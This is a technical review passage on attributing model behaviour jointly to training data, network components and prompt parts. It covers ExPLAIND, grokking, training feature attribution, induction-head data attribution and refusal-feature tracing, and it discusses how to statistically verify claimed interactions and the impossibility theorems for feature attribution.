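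| | w₁ | w₂ | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the first update, only w₂ moves, by 1. The slope of the output with respect to w₂ is 1, so the entry for w₂ is 1. In the second update, both weights move by 1 while both slopes rise from 1 to 2. The average slope is 1.5, so each weight's entry is 1.5.

| | Through w₁ | Through w₂ | Total |
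|---|---|---|---|
| Example A (step 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Example B (step 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The row totals attribute the output to training examples, and the column totals attribute it to weights. Each step used a single example here, so the row totals also attribute the output to training steps. A test input of x = 2 would have its own table, with every entry twice as large. In a real network, one can add up the entries for a layer's weights or a category's examples in the same way.

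### Checking the arithmetic

A computer has to estimate the average slope from a limited number of points along each update. Eichin and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained on modular addition and on two convolutional networks, one that distinguishes cats from dogs and one that reads handwritten digits. With 100 points per update, the reconstructed outputs gave the same classifications as the trained networks in every case. With ten points, agreement was still above 99% for the image networks but only 74.8% for the transformer.

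These results show that the entries add up to the correct total, but not that the credit is assigned to the right entries. A table with the whole output credited to one arbitrary example would also have the correct total.

Eichin and colleagues tested the wethe scores for weights more directly by setting the lowest-scoring 70% to 99% of the digit network's weights to zero, leaving the output layer intact. The pruned network was about as accurate as one pruned with an established method that retrains the network between rounds of pruning. Its outputs also stayed closer to those of the original network, perhaps partly because retraining changes the remaining weights.

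### What the combined view found

Eichin and colleagues used their method to study *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data and then, after much more training, suddenly becomes able to solve new problems. Their transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It had memorised the training problems by about step 800 but didn't reach 100% accuracy on new ones until step 1,939.

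The output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The middle layers became influential next, then the input embeddings, which turn each number into a list of values the network can process. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the middle layers develop a general way to represent the problem, and that the input and output layers then adapt to it.

To test this, they copied the attention layer and the first feed-forward layer from the finished model into a network that was otherwise random. This network learned to solve new problems within 200 steps, without first memorising the training data. They also copied the finished model's outer layers into earlier versions of the network, which improved accuracy, whereas copying other combinations of layers reduced it. These swaps are good evidence that the layers depend on each other, while the tensor's role was to help choose which layers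 to swap.

The tensor also showed which training problems influenced which test problems through the output layer. After memorisation, this influence rose and fell in a regular cycle as the difference between the training and test answers changed. Scoring data and components separately would not have located this pattern in a particular layer at a particular stage.

A second study covered EuroLLM, a multilingual language model with 1.7 billion weights. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the learning up to about step 60,000, after which attention layers became more important. Eichin and colleagues had only 37 saved versions of the model, so for each one they simulated a single update on a batch resembling the original data. The scores summed to within about 0.01% of the average change in loss, but this accuracy applies only to the simulated updates, not to the model's full training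 on 4 trillion tokens. The study also doesn't show which texts mattered, because they added up the contributions of all examples in the batch.

This compromise was necessary because the full tensor is very large. For every test input, it has one entry for each combination of training step, weight, training example and output. With roughly 100,000 weights, 1,939 training steps and 4,000 training problems, the addition transformer would produce almost 800 billion entries for one output on one test problem. Adding up gradients for groups of examples in advance avoids storing most of these entries. Leaving out training steps also helps. In a test on handwritten digits, the reconstruction stayed accurate with 40% of the steps omitted. Even so, analysing the smaller networks took about 20 hours on a large GPU.

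### Credit is not the effect of removal

The two-weight example shows why an exact division of the output can poorly predict the effect of an intervention. If the developer removes example A, training consists only of the update on B, which now starts from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The final output is then 1 instead of 4, so removing A lowers it by 3, although A's credit was only 1.

With neither A nor B, the output is 0. With either alone it is 1, and with both it is 4, so their interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. The Shapley value gives each example 2, as expected for two identical examples. The tensor gives 1 to A and 3 to B, crediting the whole interaction to B because B came second.

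Individual entries can mislead in the same way. The entry for A and w₁ is zero because A didn't move that weight. But w₁ moved during B's update only because A had already changed w₂. Without A, w₁ would have stayed at 1, and its credit of 1.5 would have disappeared.

A large entry doesn't imply an interaction either. If the output were a weighted sum of the inputs, with the same kind of loss, each example would move the weights by a fixed amount regardless of the other examples, and removing it would change the output by exactly its credit. The tensor would have many nonzero entries even though the examples didn't interact.

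The entries are thus shares of one output from one training run, while a functional ANOVA compares outputs under different combinations of factors. Removing an example would change the starting point of every later update, but the tensor contains only the updates that happened. AdamW's divisor also makes an example's credit differ from the effect of removing it. Two identical examples in the first batch each get half the credit, although either alone would have moved the weights about as far as both together.

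Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the method for causal explanations. They also tested how well its scores predict the outputs of networks retrained on random subsets of the data. For the network that tells cats from dogs, the correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.05 for each of two established methods, TracIn and TRAK. On handwritten digits, TRAK did better except when the subsets omitted 0.1% of the examples. This test averages over possible training runs, whereas the tensor describes one run, so a low correlation doesn't mean the decomposition is wrong. But *TRAK (2023)* judges data attribution by such predictions, and by that standard an exact sum has little advantage here.

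The tensor doesn't attribute behaviour to individual parts of the prompt either, because it treats each test input as a whole. A developer could take the tensor for a prompt with an instruction and subtract the tensor for the same prompt without it. The result would divide the instruction's effect among the training examples, but it wouldn't show how large that effect would have been without some of them.

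### Which part of which training example?

Other methods combine fewer kinds of factors, and some include parts of the input. Training feature attribution finds the parts of a training example that affected a given prediction. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) introduced it for text, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) applied it to images.

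Bacha and George first score a training image by the cosine similarity between its loss gradient and the test image's loss gradient. A high score means an update on the training image should also lower the loss on the test image. They then take the gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels, which shows where a small change would alter the score most.

Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, illustrates the aim. Only one training example contains information about the second input, and the test example uses only that input. The method correctly gives all the credit to the second input of that training example. If the second input is 2 in that training example and 3 in the test example, and the penalty is 1, the prediction is 3 × 4/(4 + 1) = 2.4. Removing the training example lowers the prediction to zero, which is consistent with giving it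 all the credit.

This agreement no longer holds when the informative example has a duplicate. The prediction rises to 3 × 8/(8 + 1) = 2.67, and each copy gets an attribution of 1.33. Removing one copy lowers the prediction by only 0.27, back to 2.4.

In a test on real images, Bacha and George kept some of a training image's pixels, replaced the rest with the average colour, and updated a small network once on the result. Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The scores therefore identify useful pixels. However, keeping the top 10% lowered the loss by 0.156, the top 30% by only 0.042, and the whole image by 0.218. If pixels contributed separately and the scores ranked them correctly, the benefit wouldn't shrink and then grow again. Probably either pixels matter in combination or partly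 blank images affect training in unusual ways.

The method is most useful when a prediction depends on something missing from the test image. Bacha and George trained a classifier on pictures of cows and on pictures of sheep that had a red square in the corner. The classifier then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Because the test picture had no square, a standard method for explaining image predictions highlighted the sheep. Training feature attribution instead highlighted the red square in the training pictures. To measure the interaction, one would train one model with the squares and another without them, then test both on pictures with and without squares.

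*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024), later extended as DualXDA, connects parts of training images with parts of the test image. It replaces the network's last layer with a *support vector machine*, a classifier that keeps the boundary between classes as far as possible from the training examples. Only the examples near the boundary affect its position, so most examples get an attribution score of exactly zero. Each remaining score is a weight multiplied by the similarity between the internal features of the training image and the test image. An ordinary input attribution method can then show which regions of both images account for that similarity.

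Short lists are easier to read, but they can leave out examples that would matter if others were removed. If the developer removes an example near the boundary, the boundary may move until a similar example with a score of zero begins to affect it. The support vector machine also leaves the network's earlier layers unchanged, so the scores don't include what an example contributed to learning the features.

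### Which data built this part of the network?

Attribution can also link training data to particular components. An early attempt, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data (2023)*, trained a small classifier to detect a concept from the activations at one layer. It then used TRAK to find the training examples that mattered most for that classifier's predictions.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt the influence function to a single component. They use only the gradients and Hessian for that component's weights, and replace the test loss with a score for how well the component does its job:

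influence of example z = −(gradient of the loss on z) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the component's score).

Chen and colleagues mainly studied the *induction head*, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head raises the probability of "B". They calculated influence scores for the part of training in which these heads form, then repeated that part with changes to the data. They used four small language models, with 14 million to 160 million weights.

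Deleting high-influence examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the formation of the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Random deletions and duplications of the same size had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX and XML code. These experiments are much stronger evidence about the effect of data than an exact sum of credits, because Chen and colleagues changed the data and trained again.

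But the heads eventually reached similar scores under all these conditions, and still developed to some extent when a random 95% of the examples had no effect on training. Repetitive text therefore helped the heads form faster but was not essential. Because so many examples can have the same effect, adding up the examples' individual scores would probably overstate how much the final model depends on the highest-ranked ones.

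Restricting the calculation to one component's weights also leaves out indirect effects. An induction head relies on an earlier head that records which token came before each position. A training example could help the induction head by improving that earlier head, but the formula counts only the example's direct effect on the induction head's weights.

The same changes to the data also affected *in-context learning*, the ability to use information given earlier in the prompt. Chen and colleagues interpret this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. That may be right, but repetitive data could improve induction heads and in-context learning separately. A better test would be to ablate the induction heads in models trained with and without the influential examples. If the examples help in-context learning only through these heads, their benefit should disappear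 after the ablation.

### From components to a simple policy

Many behaviours have no known component to examine. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) therefore fit a simple model of the behaviour and trace how the training data affects that model. They studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a weighted sum of 75 features to predict the log-probability that an answer begins with "I can't". The features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a network's activations into more recognisable patterns.

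For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they made one small update and measured how it changed the features and the probability of refusing. They then estimated the change in the weights of the simple model as

(effect of the changed features) + (effect of the changed refusals).

This is a first-order estimate, so it leaves out the extra effect of both changing together. Habibi and colleagues also warn that it may miss interactions between training examples, as well as effects that build up over many updates.

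Some examples had surprisingly broad effects. Training the model to refuse "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as expected. It also strengthened the link between refusal and questions about religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and requests about copyright.

The simple model captures only part of the behaviour. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it classified 69.6% correctly, barely more than the 68.0% from always guessing the more common outcome. In a retraining test, removing examples that both the method and a human reviewer had flagged as misdirected raised accuracy from 79.5% to 84.0%. The original model had scored 85.0% without this fine-tuning, although it refused fewer harmful requests. With only 200 test prompts, one training seed and no comparison with random removal, the experiment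 can't show that the method chose the right examples.

### Three attributions side by side

The company Guide Labs built attribution into its language model Steerling-8B from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's output can be attributed to the words of the prompt, human-readable concepts and training data.

Just before the output layer, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts and a remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each logit is exactly the sum of their contributions. For example, two concepts might contribute +2.0 and −0.5 to a word's logit and the remainder +0.3, for a total of 1.8. The model also trains on text with masked words, so masking part of a prompt gives it a familiar kind of input. This reduces the usual problem that ablated inputs are unlike the training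 data.

The exact sum covers only the last step of the calculation. Two words in the prompt can interact in earlier layers and activate a concept that neither would activate alone. That concept would then appear in the sum as a single term, which would not show that the words had interacted.

The three attributions are also separate. A user can see that a word, a concept and some similar training documents are all relevant to an answer, but the scores don't show whether the word activates the concept because of those documents. Similar documents also aren't necessarily influential.

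| Method | Training data | Network | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPLAIND | Examples | Weights | Whole input |
| Training feature attribution | Regions of examples | Not covered | Whole input |
| DualView | Examples and their regions | Not covered | Regions |
| Mechanistic data attribution | Examples | One component | Set of test inputs |
| Symbolic version | Examples | Features at one layer | Set of prompts |
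| Steerling-8B (separate scores) | Similar documents | Concepts | Words |

### What a joint method would have to estimate

To measure interactions among data, components and prompts, a method needs a single value function that estimates the behaviour score after training on some of the data, ablating some components and including some parts of the prompt.

Suppose the developer from the earlier invented example suspects that a group of attention heads is responsible for the synergy between the fine-tuning documents and the instruction. The developer ablates the heads in both models, the one trained with the documents and the one trained without, and repeats the measurements. These are invented rates of the behaviour:

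| | Neither | Documents | Instruction | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads intact | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | +30 |
| Heads ablated | 10% | 15% | 35% | 45% | +5 |

The three-way interaction is 30 − 5 = 25 points, so most of the synergy between documents and instruction depends on these heads. Dividing the 80% into shares could not show this, because the interaction also depends on the other seven cells.

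The eight cells require only two trained models, since the developer can test each one with and without the instruction and the heads. But the comparison only makes sense if the heads have the same role in both models. This is plausible if both models come from brief fine-tuning of the same original. In models trained from scratch, a head in the same position may do something different, so the developer would have to match heads by what they do.

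Influence functions offer a possible shortcut, because the behaviour score can be any smooth function of the weights, including the *effect* of an instruction. Let f₁ be the score with the instruction and f₀ the score without it. The estimated change in the instruction's effect after removing training example i is then

(1/N) (∇f₁ − ∇f₀) · uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the same vector as in the ordinary influence function. This is an estimate of the interaction between one training example and the instruction, and replacing the instruction with an ablation gives the interaction between the example and a component. It could help to find candidates without retraining. However, it has the usual weaknesses of influence functions in deep networks, and it still adds up the effects of separate examples.

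A search method such as ProxySPEX could in principle include documents, heads and sentences in one list of factors. The main limit would then be the number of models the developer could train. Ten groups of documents alone would have ten main effects and 45 pairwise interactions. Fifty trained models would not be enough to estimate all 55 effects without assuming that many are zero, however often the developer tested each model.

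## How can a claimed interaction be checked?

A search through thousands of groups always has a strongest result, even if nothing interacts. A developer can test a claimed interaction in four main ways, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the results of new ablations | The fitted function has a small overall error | Whether the function names the right groups |
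| Try the search method on functions with known interactions | The method finds interactions of that kind | Whether the real model has interactions of that kind |
| Retrain without a group of examples | The group's actual effect | Whether the effect involves an interaction, unless one also removes each part separately |
| Make a new change for which rival explanations predict different results | Which of those explanations fails | Explanations nobody considered, and other prompts or models |

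### Predicting new ablations

Faithfulness is the usual test. Kang and colleagues measured it on 10,000 new random masks per input. Butler and colleagues state that high faithfulness implies accurate Fourier coefficients. This is true of the coefficients taken together, because

sum of squared errors over all Fourier coefficients = (1 − R²) × variance of the behaviour score.

A high R² guarantees much less about any one coefficient than about the overall fit. In the developer's invented table of documents and instruction, the variance is 718.75 and the interaction coefficient is 7.5. At an R² of 0.9, the squared errors in the coefficients add up to about 72, so a single coefficient could be wrong by as much as 8.5. The fitted function could therefore leave out the interaction or double its size. Converting to Möbius coefficients multiplies the error by 4 for a pair and by 32 for a group of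 five, and adds the errors of every larger group that contains the pair or the five.

The formula also assumes that each mask keeps every factor with probability one half. Suppose one sentence always adds 1 to the behaviour score, and ten other sentences add another 1 if all ten are present. A function that ignores the ten sentences has an R² of 0.996 on masks that keep half the prompt, because those masks almost never keep all ten. On masks that keep 95% of the prompt, all ten are present 60% of the time, and the same function does worse than always predicting the average. The test masks should therefore resemble the removals the developer cares about.

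Correlated factors cause a different problem. Suppose sentence C restates sentence A, and the experimenter always masks them together because they are in the same paragraph. A function with an interaction between A and B then predicts the output under every mask exactly as well as one with an interaction between C and B. Masking each sentence independently removes this ambiguity if there are enough masks to tell the functions apart. For single features, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no method can rank them all both faithfully and stably when they are correlated and equally good models can rely on different ones. The LASSO is an extreme case because it can give all the credit to one of two correlated features.

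Kang and colleagues also checked interactions against sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. They measured the share of an interaction's members that were marked. A single marked sentence scores 100%, so a method can do well without finding any combination of sentences. The marks also show what a person needs to answer the question, which may differ from what the model used.

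### Replacing the missing factor

Changing the baseline can make an interaction disappear. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally if both baselines are 0, but gives it all to the second input if the first input's baseline is 1. The interaction is then zero because the first input doesn't differ from its baseline.

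A model may also behave strangely when half the prompt is masked or half its heads are set to zero, only because such states did not occur in training. If the removed parts are instead replaced with values from other inputs, such as a head's output on another prompt, each value is realistic, but the combination may still be unrealistic.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) describes a trade-off in choosing replacement values for features in tabular data. Drawing a value without regard to the other features can create impossible combinations, but drawing it from similar cases changes what is being measured. If the other features largely determine a feature's value, the replacement will be close to the original and the feature will seem to matter little.

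With two heads, the experimenter also has to decide whether to take both replacements from the same prompt. Using different prompts breaks the usual relationship between the heads. Either way, the experimenter needs to average over many prompts so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual replacement.

A sensible check is to measure all four cells twice, once with zeros and once with values from other inputs. An interaction that appears only with zeros may come from the damage that zeroing does to the network. One that appears both times is more credible, although its size will probably differ between the two measurements.

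### Testing methods on known interactions

A tester knows exactly which interactions a handwritten function has, but a model trained on data from that function may have learned something else. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore pairs synthetic data with handcrafted models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to get a network with a known explanation: compiling a simple program into its weights, or enforcing the explanation during training.

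Oh's method recovered the interactions exactly when applied to the true functions. On models fitted to data, 86% to 91% of the pairs it ranked highest were correct, compared with 91% to 95% for methods designed to detect interactions. Some of these errors may come from the fitted models rather than the methods.

Oh also tested whether methods can tell different kinds of interaction apart when their scores are identical. The table gives an example with two on/off inputs, where a coin flip replaces any missing input. It compares an OR function when both inputs are on with an AND function when only the first is on.

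| Function | Nothing replaced | First replaced | Second replaced | Both replaced | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| AND, first on | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The interaction score is the same for the OR function, where each input makes the other unnecessary, and the AND-NOT function, where the second input blocks the first. To distinguish them, Oh adds a label such as "redundant" or "gated", based on what a feature does alone, what it does in context, and what the other features do without it. The labels for these two cases were right about three quarters of the time. Labels based on Shapley interaction scores worked about as well overall, so the improvement over scores alone comes from reporting more of the cells.

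Synthetic tests can also show why a method fails. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) varies the correlation between features separately from the strength of their interaction. Either may be the reason a method does badly on real data, where the two can rarely be varied separately.

Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) provide the largest benchmark of interaction indices in their software package *shapiq*. The benchmark has 100 test problems from 11 applications, including explaining predictions and valuing training data. For problems with up to 16 factors, they ran every combination, as many as 65,536, to calculate the indices exactly. They then measured how closely faster algorithms came to the exact values.

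No algorithm was best on every task. Regression-based algorithms did best at explaining single predictions. Algorithms that sample sets of each size separately did best at valuing training data, probably because a model's performance depends heavily on how much data it was trained on. A good result on prompts is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will also work on training data.

The benchmark measures how accurately an algorithm estimates a chosen index, not whether that index suits the user's question. Muschalik and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong index can mislead. Problems with 16 factors are also far smaller than a prompt with hundreds of sentences.

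### How noise enters

A two-factor interaction is the sum of two measurements minus the sum of two others. If the four measurement errors are independent and each has variance σ², the interaction has variance 4σ² and standard error 2σ, because subtracting a measurement adds as much variance as adding one. If the developer samples 100 answers for each cell of the invented table, the 30-point interaction has a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 46 points.

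The problem grows with the size of the group. A Möbius coefficient for k factors adds and subtracts 2ᵏ measurements, so its variance is 2ᵏσ². The standard error is 5.7σ for five factors and 32σ for ten. A Fourier coefficient instead averages all N measurements, with some signs reversed, so its variance is σ²/N whatever the size of the group.

This advantage comes from using more of the data. With two factors there is no advantage, because both coefficients use the same four cells. The Möbius coefficient of 30 has a standard error of 2σ and the Fourier coefficient of 7.5 has one of σ/2, so the ratio of coefficient to standard error is 15/σ for both. With ten factors and every combination measured once, a pair's Fourier coefficient uses all 1,024 measurements, while its Möbius coefficient still uses four.

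Fourier coefficients don't make rare triggers easier to detect, though. For a behaviour that needs all ten factors, the ten-way Fourier coefficient and its standard error are both 1,024 times smaller than their Möbius counterparts, so the ratio between them is the same.

Scores such as logits stay the same across repeated runs of the same prompt on the same model under the same settings. But a search that tries only some of the possible masks still has sampling error, because the effects it leaves out of the fit act like noise.

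### Many candidates, few interactions

Suppose ten of the 4,950 pairs among 100 sentences really interact. A test that flags 80% of the interacting pairs and 5% of the others will report about eight true interactions and 247 false ones. Only 3% of the reported interactions are real, although each test seems reasonably strict.

*Held-out confirmation* is the simplest remedy. The developer picks the strongest 20 pairs from one set of masks and measures them again on new masks. With only 20 tests, the developer can use a stricter threshold for each. The new estimates also avoid the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest of thousands of noisy results. The developer still needs to repeat training with different seeds to learn whether the interaction belongs to one training run or to the training procedure.

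Another remedy is a *permutation test*, which shuffles the data to show how large an apparent interaction can arise by chance. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM GerryMandering*, a study of bias audits of language models, that the result depends heavily on what is shuffled. Such audits often report an interaction when a model treats people with two identities more differently from a reference group than people with either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than the reference group, and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. With no interaction, it places a Muslim woman √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group. This is further than either identity alone, so the audit reports an interaction where there is none.

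Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets without interactions, based on language models' answers about 10,000 invented Indian personas. Each contained 738 pairs of identities to test. They first shuffled the identities among the personas, as a typical permutation test does, and the usual audit rule reported an average of 66 false interactions per dataset. Shuffling removes the identities' separate effects as well as their interactions, so any pair with strong separate effects stands out from the shuffled data.

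Rahul and colleagues' method fits an additive model and measures how far each pair of variables departs from it. Its permutation test preserves each variable's separate effect. Such tests shuffle only the additive model's errors, add them back to its predictions, and repeat the search. The threshold is meant to keep the chance of even one false report in the whole search at 5%. The method reported 0.09 false interactions per dataset and found 84% of the interactions that Rahul and colleagues planted. The usual rule found 32% of them with the same permutation test. The benchmark somewhat favours the new method, because the planted interactions were departures from additivity, which is what the method measures.

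Rounding answers to whole points on a questionnaire scale made every method less reliable. Suppose the underlying ratings are 3.0 with neither identity, 3.3 with either one and 3.6 with both. These are additive, but they round to 3, 3, 3 and 4, which gives an interaction of 1. With rounded answers, the new method made at least one false report in 20% of datasets, four times the intended rate. The other published methods tested did so in at least 73%. Such a report is false only if the behaviour score is the underlying rating, because the interaction is real in the rounded answers.

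### Removing groups and choosing a decisive test

A retraining test for an interaction between two groups of examples needs controls that remove the same amount of data. Lee and colleagues deleted each family of arithmetic examples, 3,200 of 25,600 blocks of text, and compared the result with a random deletion of the same size. Deleting two families would remove 6,400 blocks, so it would need to be compared with a random deletion of 6,400. Otherwise, the effect of having less data could look like an interaction between the families.

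A new intervention is most informative when the explanations predict different results for it. For example, if sentence C restates sentence A, the developer can keep B and remove A or C.

| Sentences kept | Only A works with B | Only C works with B | Either works with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Behaviour occurs | No behaviour | Behaviour occurs |
| C and B | No behaviour | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour occurs |

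Two new prompts can separate three explanations that fit every earlier mask. A new measurement can also separate numerical rules. If the developer has measured only the first three cells of the invented table, an additive rule predicts 50% for the fourth and a multiplicative rule predicts 80%. The developer should write down both predictions, and how many answers to sample, before running the test. The synonym test on the trolley prompt was also meant to separate explanations, but it omitted the replacement that would have separated the remaining ones.

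Rahul and colleagues checked their audit of real models in a similar way, by changing two identities of the same persona while keeping everything else fixed. This reproduced the interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation in all 13 open models. It also revealed an interaction between caste and class in 12 of them, which the original sample had too little data to detect. The same pairs of identities still interacted when they reworded the prompt, but the direction of the effect depended on the wording. A developer could therefore rely on the finding that two factors interact, but not on the direction of the effect.

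### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular scores can be no better than guessing for questions about small changes to an input, such as whether raising an applicant's income slightly would raise the predicted chance of getting a loan. The theorem covers scores that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete scores satisfy the efficiency axiom, so they add up to the whole change from the baseline. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

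The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a flexible class that includes simple functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks can be.

Suppose the user uses the score to choose between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input. The user's worst-case chances of being right when the first description is true and when the second is true add up to at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

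Two models can get the same complete attribution score even when a small increase in a feature has opposite effects on their outputs. Suppose each model f has one feature, with a current value of 0 and a baseline of 1. A complete score must equal f(0) − f(1). As the feature increases from 0 to 1, one model's output rises and then returns to its starting value, while the other's falls and then returns. In both models f(0) = f(1), so both scores are zero.

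This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight real datasets. They checked whether attribution methods could be used to tell if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

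The theorem still applies when a method reports interactions, because the models in the proof have no interactions. Each model is a sum of functions of single features, so the interaction scores are all zero and can't be used to distinguish the models.

However, most questions in this report concern factors that are either present or absent, which the theorem doesn't directly cover, and interactions do help with those. The two invented developers with identical Shapley values saw different drops when they removed the documents. Adding half the interaction to the documents' Shapley value gives the right drop in both cases, 25 + 15 = 40 points for one developer and 25 + 0 = 25 points for the other. With more factors, the developer needs every interaction that affects the removal, or good reason to think the missing ones are small.

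In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion by asking whether an explanation narrows down what the model might be computing. They prove that SHAP doesn't do this if the model could be any decision tree, and that gradients don't if it could be any smooth function. Explanations become informative under stronger assumptions about the model. Sparsity and low degree are assumptions of this kind, so the evidence for them matters as much as the score.

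Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly to answer it. In one example with ten pixels and a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect sensitivity over 90% of the time without false alarms. Testing the effect of a particular removal usually takes far fewer runs.

### Can people use interaction explanations?

An interaction that passes all these tests may still be of little use if people misread it. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, only a few participants could correctly read a heat map showing how two features jointly affected a prediction. Some participants wanted to choose which pairs to see, and *EUCA* suggests that a system could highlight the pairs with the strongest interactions. The problem gets worse with more factors, and Muschalik and colleagues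 warn that showing many interactions could overload users and lead to misinterpretation.

Developers may find interactions more useful than the general public does. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers. Participants generally preferred attribution to groups of training examples rather than to single ones. They also wanted stable results and tools that let them follow their own hunches when debugging. These preferences support attribution to groups, but they don't show whether interaction scores help people.

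*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) called for user studies and better ways to display interactions. A direct test would give some developers additive scores and others interaction scores for the same model, then ask both groups to predict what happens when they remove particular sentences or documents. Comparing their predictions with the actual results would show whether the interaction scores help.
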